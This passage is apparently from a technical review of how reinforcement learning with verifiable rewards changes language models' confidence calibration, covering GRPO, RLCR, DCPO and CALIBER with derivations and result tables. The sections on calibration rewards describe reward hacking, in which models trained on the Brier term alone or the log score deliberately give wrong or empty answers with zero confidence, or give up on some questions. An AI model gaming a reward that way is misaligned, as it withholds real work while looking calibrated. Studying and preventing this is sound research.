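The algorithm then makes every token of an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes the advantage as (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With p = 0.3, the denominator, which is the standard deviation of r, is about 0.46, so a right attempt has an advantage of 0.7/0.46 ≈ 1.53 and a wrong one has −0.3/0.46 ≈ −0.65.

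The simplest possible model chooses between one right answer and one wrong answer, and a single number z, called a logit, controls the choice:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so dp/dz = p(1 − p).

With the plain reward, the average reward is p. Gradient ascent changes z in proportion to the slope of the average reward, p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, the probability of the right answer then changes at the rate

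dp/dt = (dp/dz) · (dz/dt) = p²(1 − p)².

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also divides the push on z by √(p(1 − p)). The rate becomes

dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5.

At p = 0.3, the plain rate is 0.21² = 0.044 and the GRPO rate is 0.21^1.5 = 0.096. Both rates are positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the right answer's probability keeps rising toward one and the wrong answer's keeps falling toward zero. The table gives the training time each method needs when p starts at 0.3.

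| Probability of the right answer | Time with plain reward | Time with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 112 | 21 |
| 0.999 | 1,016 | 65 |

When the success rate is close to one, cutting the failure rate to a tenth multiplies the training time by about ten with the plain reward, but only by about three with GRPO.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reach the same result without assuming a single logit. They show that the plain reward maximises p, while an idealised GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, which also increases with p but is much steeper near zero and one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that the division makes GRPO's gradient a biased estimate of the gradient of p. For a single problem, this bias changes how fast p changes but not where it ends up. When a model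 trains on many problems and can't solve them all, the bias also changes which problems have the most influence. Davis and Recht say they don't know why the arcsine would be a good choice, and see no reason to prefer any transformation to p itself.

### When the push stops

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. If it can never solve the problem, training on its own attempts can't help, and Davis and Recht point out that refining the algorithm doesn't change this.

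The same happens when all eight attempts succeed, so real training slows near p = 1 more than the idealised formula predicts. In the one-logit model, the average push on z equals the average standard deviation of the group's rewards. At p = 0.99, the push is about 0.026 for groups of eight, compared with 0.099 in the idealised case and 0.010 with the plain reward.

The original version of GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from, which can stop p from reaching one. With the plain reward and a penalty of strength β, the best z is the starting z plus 1/β. A model that starts at p = 0.3 would stop at 0.76 with β = 0.5, but would go past 0.999 with β = 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success probability converges to a fixed value above the reference model's. Damani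 and colleagues trained without the penalty, as did two other groups whose results appear below.

### Whether the reward favours a single solution

A problem usually has many correct traces, which may differ in method or only in wording. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR makes a model put all its probability on one of them. They state in Proposition 4.1 ("Mode Collapse") that any optimal solution does this when the objective has no term that rewards variety.

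As stated, the proposition is false. A model that writes one correct trace half the time and a different correct trace the other half is always right, so it earns the maximum average reward of 1. The proof relies on the fact that at least one optimal solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of possible solutions. Here the corners are the models that always write the same trace. But when several corners are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. The longer proof in the paper's appendix acknowledges that any distribution over correct traces is optimal, and shows only that an optimum at a corner uses a single trace. Davis and Recht correctly describe the optimum as a total probability of one on the set of correct answers.

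The reward therefore permits collapse without requiring it, but the training algorithm can still favour it. Suppose a model writes correct trace A with probability 20%, correct trace B with probability 10%, and a wrong trace with probability 70%, and a separate logit controls each. The slope of the average reward with respect to a trace's logit is

(probability of the trace) × (its reward − average reward),

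which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B. The model writes A more often, so A gets the larger push and pulls further ahead. By the time the model is right 90% of the time, it writes A 75% of the time and B 15%. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 92% and 7%. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all the pushes equally, so GRPO follows the same path faster. An algorithm that instead multiplied the odds of every correct trace by the same factor would also approach perfect accuracy, but would keep A and B at two to one.

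Real traces share tokens and parameters, so these proportions are only illustrative. The share of the right answer approaches one whether or not the traces collapse, but token confidence approaches its maximum everywhere only if they collapse. If traces A and B are equally likely and differ from one token onward, the answer is certain, but each trace's version of that token has a probability of only 50%.

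### Certainty on new problems

On a problem outside the training set, no reward connects the model's growing certainty to the right answer. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a model's probabilities change smoothly as its input changes, so a model that is almost certain on a training problem tends to be almost certain on similar problems too. But whether an answer is correct can change abruptly from one problem to a similar one. For example, the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 is 9, but for 7¹⁰¹ it is 11. A model that had learned to answer 9 to the first problem with near certainty might also answer 9 to the second.

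Training can also sharpen a model's answers in general, by making likely tokens more likely. Suppose that on a new problem the model gives a tempting wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and three other answers 10% each. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the three less common answers become rarer, the tempting wrong answer rises to 57%, and the right one rises to 32%, so accuracy improves slightly. Squaring again mostly strengthens the tempting wrong answer, which rises to 75% while the right one falls to 24%.

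This probably helps explain Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that answer shares no longer match accuracy after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. An earlier section showed that confidence can justifiably move toward zero or one if accuracy moves with it, so only comparing the two on new problems can show whether training has gone too far.

### Measured effects on calibration

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO for about 120 steps, with the model's long reasoning mode switched off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure is like ECE but counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

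Those last two figures are averages over five benchmarks for confidence based on token probabilities. Verbalized confidence gave different results, as the table shows. Two of the published averages do not match the individual benchmark results, so the table uses averages recalculated from those results.

| Confidence reading | Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Positive calibration error | 0.31 | 0.36 |
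| Token-based | ECE | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Token-based | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Verbalized | Positive calibration error | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Verbalized | ECE | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Verbalized | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The overconfidence measure got worse only for the token-based reading. ECE improved for both the token-based reading and verbalized confidence, but accuracy also rose by about 11 points, which by itself would lower ECE. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm. AUROC fell on all five benchmarks for verbalized confidence and on four of the five for the token-based reading.

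The direction of the change in the token-based results is believable, but the exact figures aren't reliable. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Over 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.98 would require an average token probability of about 0.99998, so the figure is presumably an average per token, which measures how predictable the text is. Positive calibration error should never exceed ECE, because it adds up only some of the same gaps between confidence and accuracy, but after training it does. The published figures may be averages over just the answers in overconfident bins. In that case, the overconfident answers became more overconfident while the error over all answers fell. The average confidence of 0.88 doesn't fit the reported ECE either, because with accuracy at 49% it would imply an ECE of at least 0.39.

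Damani and colleagues measured verbalized confidence before and after training a model on mathematics. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC dropped to slightly below chance. On five datasets unlike the training problems, including trivia and graduate science, ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49 even though accuracy improved from 47.8% to 52.5%. They also trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other datasets.

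A model that always reported 100% confidence would do almost exactly as well as these RLVR models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | Other datasets | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

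AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four cases, so the reported confidences contained almost no information about which answers were right. Damani and colleagues removed division by the standard deviation from GRPO, so that step can't be the cause. The way they asked for confidence may have contributed. They prompted the original model to give a confidence along with its answer. They didn't prompt the RLVR model to do this, so after it finished its answer, they added the start of a sentence stating its confidence and let the model fill in the number.

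Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, report much better results for reinforcement learning. They compared models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces with versions then trained with reinforcement learning. They measured verbalized confidence on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
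|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Imitation, then RL on code | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B | Imitation, then RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 |

The larger model's accuracy fell, so higher accuracy can't explain its result. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence moved away from one, from about 90% to about 70%. At 14 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 80% both before and after.

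The results were weaker on factual questions. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE on both factual benchmarks, but ECE remained higher than in ordinary chat models of the same size in all four comparisons. The difference was marginal at 32 billion parameters. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined to answer 2,492 questions, compared with 76 for the imitation-trained version and 63 for the version with reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from imitation.

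These findings need not contradict those of Damani and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues' models started from long traces full of checks and alternatives, and could write up to 32,000 tokens. As earlier sections described, verbalized confidence depends heavily on this material. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, which after RLVR wrote about 90 tokens per answer on HotpotQA and then had to state its confidence immediately. Zeng and colleagues' comparison is also less controlled, because other organisations trained the models on different data. It shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always ruin verbalized confidence, but it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers improved it.

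### GRPO with random outcomes

A model that becomes 100% confident in the right answer to a mathematics problem has made no mistake. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on questions where certainty is never appropriate. Each question had a yes-or-no outcome drawn at random with a fixed probability, which the model had to predict. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best strategy is to report the true probability.

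In the first experiment, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a very simple model chose predictions between 0.01 and 0.99. Training with GRPO pushed its predictions to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half, and to 0.01 for every category below. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells, using data from real experiments.

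| Algorithm | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO and PPO are alternative algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Accuracy was nearly identical for all four when predictions above 0.5 counted as yes.

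The cause is easiest to see for a question whose true probability is 0.7, when the model's predictions already cluster around 0.7. All the predictions in a group face the same outcome. If the answer is yes, raising a prediction slightly raises its reward at a rate of 1/0.7 = 1.43. If the answer is no, it lowers the reward at a rate of 1/0.3 = 3.33. On average the two effects cancel:

0.7 × 1.43 − 0.3 × 3.33 = 0.

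The rare but heavy penalties for a no would keep the prediction from rising, but they also spread the group's rewards more widely, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them more. After the division, a yes and a no push the prediction equally hard in opposite directions. The average push is proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the prediction rises until it reaches the maximum. For any true probability p, the push is proportional to 2p − 1, which explains why predictions went to the maximum when p was above one half and to the minimum when it was below.

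Here the division biases where training ends up. In the derivation for mathematics, where the attempts in a group could differ in correctness, it only sped up movement toward the same end point. The bias matters for mathematics once the reward includes a stated probability, as it does in the methods in the next section.

### Where in a trace confidence is informative

Final scores can't show how training changes confidence within a trace. Li and colleagues compared four versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One had no further training. The other three trained on the same mix of mathematics problems but by different methods:

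- Supervised fine-tuning on traces by a 32-billion-parameter teacher, keeping only those with correct answers.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO and a reward for correct answers.
- On-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and the teacher's probabilities for each token serve as the training target.

The researchers measured token confidence, with k = 20, at three stages. Before any reasoning, they used the first token's confidence to predict whether the model's majority answer would be right. During reasoning, they stopped traces whose windowed confidence fell below a threshold. After reasoning, they sampled 256 traces per problem, kept the 10% with the highest average confidence, and took a vote among those. The table gives averages over four benchmarks: two years of the AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier competition) and 500 MATH problems.

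| Training | AUROC of the first-token score | Accuracy, vote of all traces | Accuracy, vote of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the least reliable confidence before reasoning and the most reliable after it. In plots of average confidence on the AIME 2024 problems, right and wrong traces are almost indistinguishable at first after reinforcement learning, then separate quickly once the model has committed to an approach. After supervised fine-tuning, right traces have somewhat higher confidence nearly throughout. After distillation, right traces start out with higher confidence, but wrong traces have higher confidence by the later part of the trace.

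Li and colleagues relate the late separation to the training signal, which grades whole attempts rather than individual tokens. The reinforcement-learned model's initial confidence has an AUROC of 0.32, which is well below chance, although they describe it as a weak signal. Reversing the ranking would give 0.68, better than the distilled model. On the 500 MATH problems, where the estimate is most reliable, the reversed figure would be 0.745. Confidence at the first token therefore carried information about difficulty, but it was higher on harder problems.

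They offer no tested explanation for the reversal after distillation. One possibility is that failed attempts keep restating the same steps, which makes the next token easy to predict.

The plots pool different problems, so any confidence gap between right and wrong traces may partly reflect problem difficulty. The vote avoids this because it compares traces on the same problem. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, keeping only the most confident tenth of traces in the vote raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so its confidence must have tended to be higher on good attempts than on bad ones. Taking only the most confident trace did no better than the ordinary vote, at 56.9%.

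When traces were stopped during reasoning, the best training method depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, the supervised fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when stopping cut the tokens to 30% of the full amount. These figures are far below the accuracy of the vote, so they appear to be averages over individual surviving traces. The reinforcement-learned model improved from 21.6% to 25.1% at half the tokens, but fell to 22.9% at 30% of the tokens. On the MATH problems, the distilled model gained most, from 72.6% to 79.2%.

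### Using only the informative part

PosConf, Li and colleagues' proposed method, leaves out confidence from the parts of a trace where it is misleading. For a finished trace, it averages token confidence over the last 40% if the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and over the first 60% if the model was distilled. For early stopping, it excludes the first 20% of a trace for models trained with reinforcement learning and the last 40% for distilled models. In an unfinished trace, it estimates positions from the median length of 32 earlier traces on the same problem.

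PosConf raised the accuracy of the model trained with reinforcement learning to 63.5% when the vote used the top 5% of traces, 6.1 points above the ordinary vote. About 60% of that gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 44.0%, or between four and five more problems out of 30. On the 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.6%. For the distilled model, PosConf reduced the accuracy lost by selecting confident traces, but a vote of the top 10% still reached only 55.0%, compared with 58.5% from counting every trace.

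PosConf helped the distilled model more when the model stopped early. With 30% of the tokens, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 26.7% with PosConf and 23.5% without it. With 40% of the tokens, the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 26.1% with PosConf and 22.1% without it.

Li and colleagues chose the intervals by looking at AIME 2024, so the results on that benchmark don't test whether the intervals carry over to new problems. The other three benchmarks do test this, and they showed similar patterns. Every model in the study came from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, with one training run for each method. The comparison is a good way to isolate the effect of the training method in that model, but the intervals may differ in other models.

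### Extreme confidence that still ranks answers

A model can become overconfident and still rank its answers well if training pushes its confidence toward zero or one without changing the order of the answers. Suppose that answers with confidence 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 are correct 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, and that training doubles the log-odds of each confidence. The confidences become 0.69, 0.94 and 0.99. If accuracy stays the same, the model is now overconfident at all three levels, but AUROC does not change because the order is the same. Halving the log-odds would restore the original confidences.

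The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA comes close to this case. The average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, almost as bad as constant certainty, but an AUROC of 0.72. Its verbalized confidence had nearly the same ECE but an AUROC of 0.50. Token probabilities can differ between two answers, for example 0.999 and 0.98, even when the model says "100%" for both. On mathematics, however, the token probabilities ranked answers hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

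Training can make confidence worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters during GRPO. They scored each response by its average log-probability per token and compared right and wrong responses to the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty. AUROC fell steadily as accuracy rose, ending at 0.63 for the 1.5B model and 0.54 for the 7B model on AIME 2025. They had also left out the division by the standard deviation, so that step did not cause the decline.

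Their Theorem 3 gives part of the reason. GRPO's update raises the average log-probability of right responses relative to wrong ones, but a larger average gap does not guarantee a better ranking. Suppose two right responses both score −0.3 and two wrong ones both score −0.4. The average gap is 0.1 and the ranking is perfect. If the right ones move to −0.05 and −0.35 and the wrong ones to −0.3 and −0.7, the gap triples to 0.3, but one of the four right–wrong pairs is now in the wrong order, so AUROC falls to 0.75. The theorem shows only that the ranking need not improve. Wang and colleagues suggest the ranking got worse because GRPO overfits easy problems and makes the model's text more predictable in general, including in wrong responses.

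This conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues, whose model, also trained with reinforcement learning, ranked its own attempts well enough to improve a vote. Both studies compared attempts at the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained a general chat model, allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and added a small bonus for keeping token probabilities spread out. Wang and colleagues trained models already specialised in mathematics, capped responses at about 3,000 tokens and used no such bonus. The bonus could plausibly preserve differences in token confidence that would otherwise disappear, and longer responses leave more room for right and wrong attempts to diverge, but neither study tested these explanations.

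Confidence readings near zero or one are acceptable for choosing among finished attempts, provided that a test on graded problems shows that they still rank attempts correctly. Choosing requires only a good ranking, while stopping when confidence reaches a fixed threshold requires calibration.

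## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to report lower confidence in a wrong answer. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and make the reward depend on it. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then reports a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one,

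reward = y − (q − y)².

The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q, which is the quantity the Brier score averages. A correct answer therefore receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and an incorrect one receives −q².

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. A model that reports 0.6 earns 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. A model that reports 1 earns 1 or −1, for an average of only 0.20. In general, if the chance of being correct is p, the average reward is

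p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the reported confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting p. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated but receives no reward. Damani and colleagues prove both properties in their Theorem 1.

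Without the correctness term, a model could earn the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues continued training an RLVR-trained model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### When a reward favours wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it is unsafe in this role. It adds log q to the reward for a correct answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for an incorrect one. An honest model then earns, on average,

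p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

When the chance of success is 60%, a real attempt has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. A real attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. Each question had five options with hidden probabilities. The model received between zero and five past draws and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Few predictions in this game can warrant 65% confidence. The model trained with the Brier term was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the log score gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where the log-score model's accuracy was 59.5%, compared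 with 62.1% for the Brier model.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards a model can't game in this way. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for an incorrect one. They require that f never falls and g never rises as q increases, that the honest report earns the most, and that an honest model never earns less by having a better chance of being correct. Their Theorem 1 shows that a smooth reward meets all three requirements exactly when

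f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q, and f ≥ g as q approaches 0.

The equation ensures that a model maximizes its average reward by reporting its true confidence. The last condition ensures that a model that does so gets a higher average reward when it is more likely to be correct. An honest model's average reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at low confidence, so it is enough to check the difference there.

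RLCR only just passes, since correct and incorrect answers both earn 0 when the reported confidence q is 0. If the weight of the Brier term were doubled, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 would earn −1 and an incorrect one 0. A model that honestly reported its chance of being correct, p, would then earn 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model would earn more by deliberately answering incorrectly and reporting a confidence of 0. The log score fails because its penalty for low confidence in a correct answer has no limit. An unlimited penalty for high confidence in a wrong answer is harmless. One of the safe rewards that Tan and colleagues propose has such a penalty, with f = q for a correct answer and g = q + log(1 − q) for an incorrect one. When the true chance is 70%, reporting 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while reporting 50% lowers it by only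 0.05. The Brier term lowers it by 0.04 in both cases, so Tan and colleagues' reward is better suited to users who mind overconfidence more than underconfidence.

Tan and colleagues also report that models game unsafe rewards on practical datasets by giving up on some questions but not others. Good average accuracy may therefore not rule out this behavior.

### Results on mathematics

Damani and colleagues ran RLCR on the same base model and mathematics problems as in their RLVR experiment. The table also includes a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained only to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct. The other tasks are trivia, common sense and science questions.

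| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLVR and a second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Accuracy on mathematics hardly differs between the rows, so the fall in ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 reflects a change in the reported confidence. The second model ranked answers better than RLCR did, but using it requires training and running another large model.

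The last row adds a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. Damani and colleagues had found the model's analyses of its own mathematics too generic, so they fine-tuned it on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. Much of this loss was superficial, because the model often found the right answer while reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers there brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

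The reward affects calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty does. On HotpotQA, asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

### Whether the calibration reward costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like RLCR's must cost accuracy in an overconfident model. Their argument treats each trace as carrying a fixed confidence. The model can then lower its average confidence only by writing high-confidence traces less often. If correct traces tend to carry higher confidence, it will also write correct traces less often. Formally, they show that the overlap between the direction that raises accuracy and the direction that improves calibration is

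−(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(correctness, confidence).

In an overconfident model the slope is positive, and they assume that the covariance is positive too, so the two directions conflict.

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) uses one reward for the reasoning and answer tokens and another for the confidence tokens, and each reward affects only its own tokens. The first depends only on whether the answer is correct. The second is −|q − t|, where q is the model's stated confidence and t is the average of this attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate of all eight attempts at the problem.

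Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. DCPO reduced ECE from 0.435 before any training to 0.128, a reduction that Ma and colleagues emphasise, but RLCR reduced it almost as much, to 0.139. Nearly all of DCPO's advantage over RLCR is therefore in accuracy.

Other researchers have since repeated the comparison. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* both report training Qwen3-8B with each method, and *CALIBER* includes RLCR runs on two other models. The table gives accuracy on mathematics, which is comparable only within a row because the benchmarks differ.

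| Source | Parameters | Reward for correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 7 billion | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 billion | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| *CALIBER* | 7 billion | 78.9% | 78.6% | – |
| *CALIBER* | 30 billion | 83.3% | 82.6% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | 8 billion | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |

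RLCR's accuracy is usually within a point of that achieved by training on correctness alone. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the correctness-only model scored 57.4% when asked to state its confidence, as the RLCR model was. It scored 60.4% without that request, so using that figure makes the gap look larger. DCPO beat RLCR by about four points in two comparisons and trailed it slightly in a third. RLCR can still lower accuracy outside mathematics. In *CALIBER*, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% on graduate science questions after RLCR and 59.9% after ordinary RLVR.

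### Reconciling the theorem with the conflict

Theorem 1 assumes that the model can report any confidence with any answer, and it describes the best behaviour that training could reach. The conflict argument instead describes one training step for a model whose confidence is tied to its traces. An RLCR model's confidence isn't tied to its traces in this way, because the model can write the same solution and then report 0.5 instead of 0.95.

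The conflict argument also leaves out changes in accuracy, though raising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. Suppose half of a model's traces carry 95% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the other half carry 75% confidence and are right 30% of the time. Average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 45%, a gap of 40 points. If the model writes only the second kind, its average confidence falls to 75%, but its accuracy falls to 30% and the gap grows to 45 points. The proof counts the fall in confidence as an improvement because it compares confidence with a fixed accuracy.

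RLCR's reward shows the same thing directly. For a given report q, a correct answer earns 2q more than an incorrect one:

[1 − (1 − q)²] − (−q²) = 2q.

Under ordinary RLVR, the reward for a correct answer is always 1 higher than for a wrong one. RLCR strengthens the incentive to be right when the model reports more than 50% confidence, as an overconfident model usually does. It weakens the incentive on hard problems once the model has learned to report low confidence in them. When the model reports 10% confidence, the reward for a correct answer is only 0.2 higher than for a wrong one.

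This may explain part of what Ma and colleagues observed. On the three easier benchmarks, RLCR was 1.6 to 3.0 points more accurate than the correctness-only model that also stated its confidence, but it was 7.2 and 4.2 points less accurate on the two years of the AIME. Each exam has only 30 problems, so these losses amount to about two problems and one, respectively. Difficulty can't fully explain the results, because in their runs with Qwen3-14B, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all five benchmarks.

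A more practical conflict arises because RLCR gives every token of an attempt the same reward. A correct solution receives 0.99 if the model then reports 90% confidence, but 0.51 if it reports 30%, and training attributes that difference partly to the reasoning. DCPO prevents this by not applying the confidence reward to the tokens of the reasoning and answer. When Ma and colleagues removed this separation and kept everything else, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. The separation also protects against deliberate failure, although the confidence reward can still affect the answer indirectly because the answer and the confidence report share the model's parameters.

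DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because, as Tan and colleagues point out, the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts but can't tell which attempts are correct. The target is 0.85 for a correct attempt and 0.35 for an incorrect one. Reporting the true rate of 0.70 gives an average error of 0.21, while reporting 0.85 gives 0.15. The reward therefore favours overconfidence on problems that the model usually solves and, by the same reasoning, underconfidence on those it usually fails. A squared difference would make 0.70 the best report.

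### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to report its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first report is compared with the success rate of all the model's attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was correct. Both reports earn a reward based on squared error, in addition to the reward for correctness.

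For Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, the final confidence report had an ECE of 0.028 on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for the best method with a single report. Accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% for ordinary RLVR. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on the same problems. The larger model's ECE was 0.022, but another method scored 0.023 with reports that were barely better than chance at ranking answers.

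The tests on science and trivia questions avoid the checkpoint problem. In these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was correct and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. The changes therefore reflect information that emerged while the model was answering. Measuring the change from the first report also removes the effect of any difficulty already reflected in that report, which comparing only final reports would not do. However, the changes are modest, and some may reflect difficulty that became apparent only after the model started answering.

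The researchers also swapped the targets, training the first report on the single attempt and the second on the group. On mathematics, the swap made no clear difference to the smaller model but raised the larger model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. On the other tasks, the original arrangement had a lower ECE in all six comparisons.

The first report was hard to train because its target is the same for every attempt at a problem. If the model reports nearly the same number each time, the rewards barely differ and it learns almost nothing. In early runs the reports narrowed to a few values and never spread out again, so the researchers trained the first report alone for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

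### Confidence values that the model never tries

Wang and colleagues find the same obstacle in other methods, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. When they sampled ten responses per question from three open models, fewer than 5% of the responses reported confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

The push on a value's logit is therefore the probability of reporting that value multiplied by how far its average reward exceeds the overall average (their Proposition 1). The competing traces described earlier follow the same rule.

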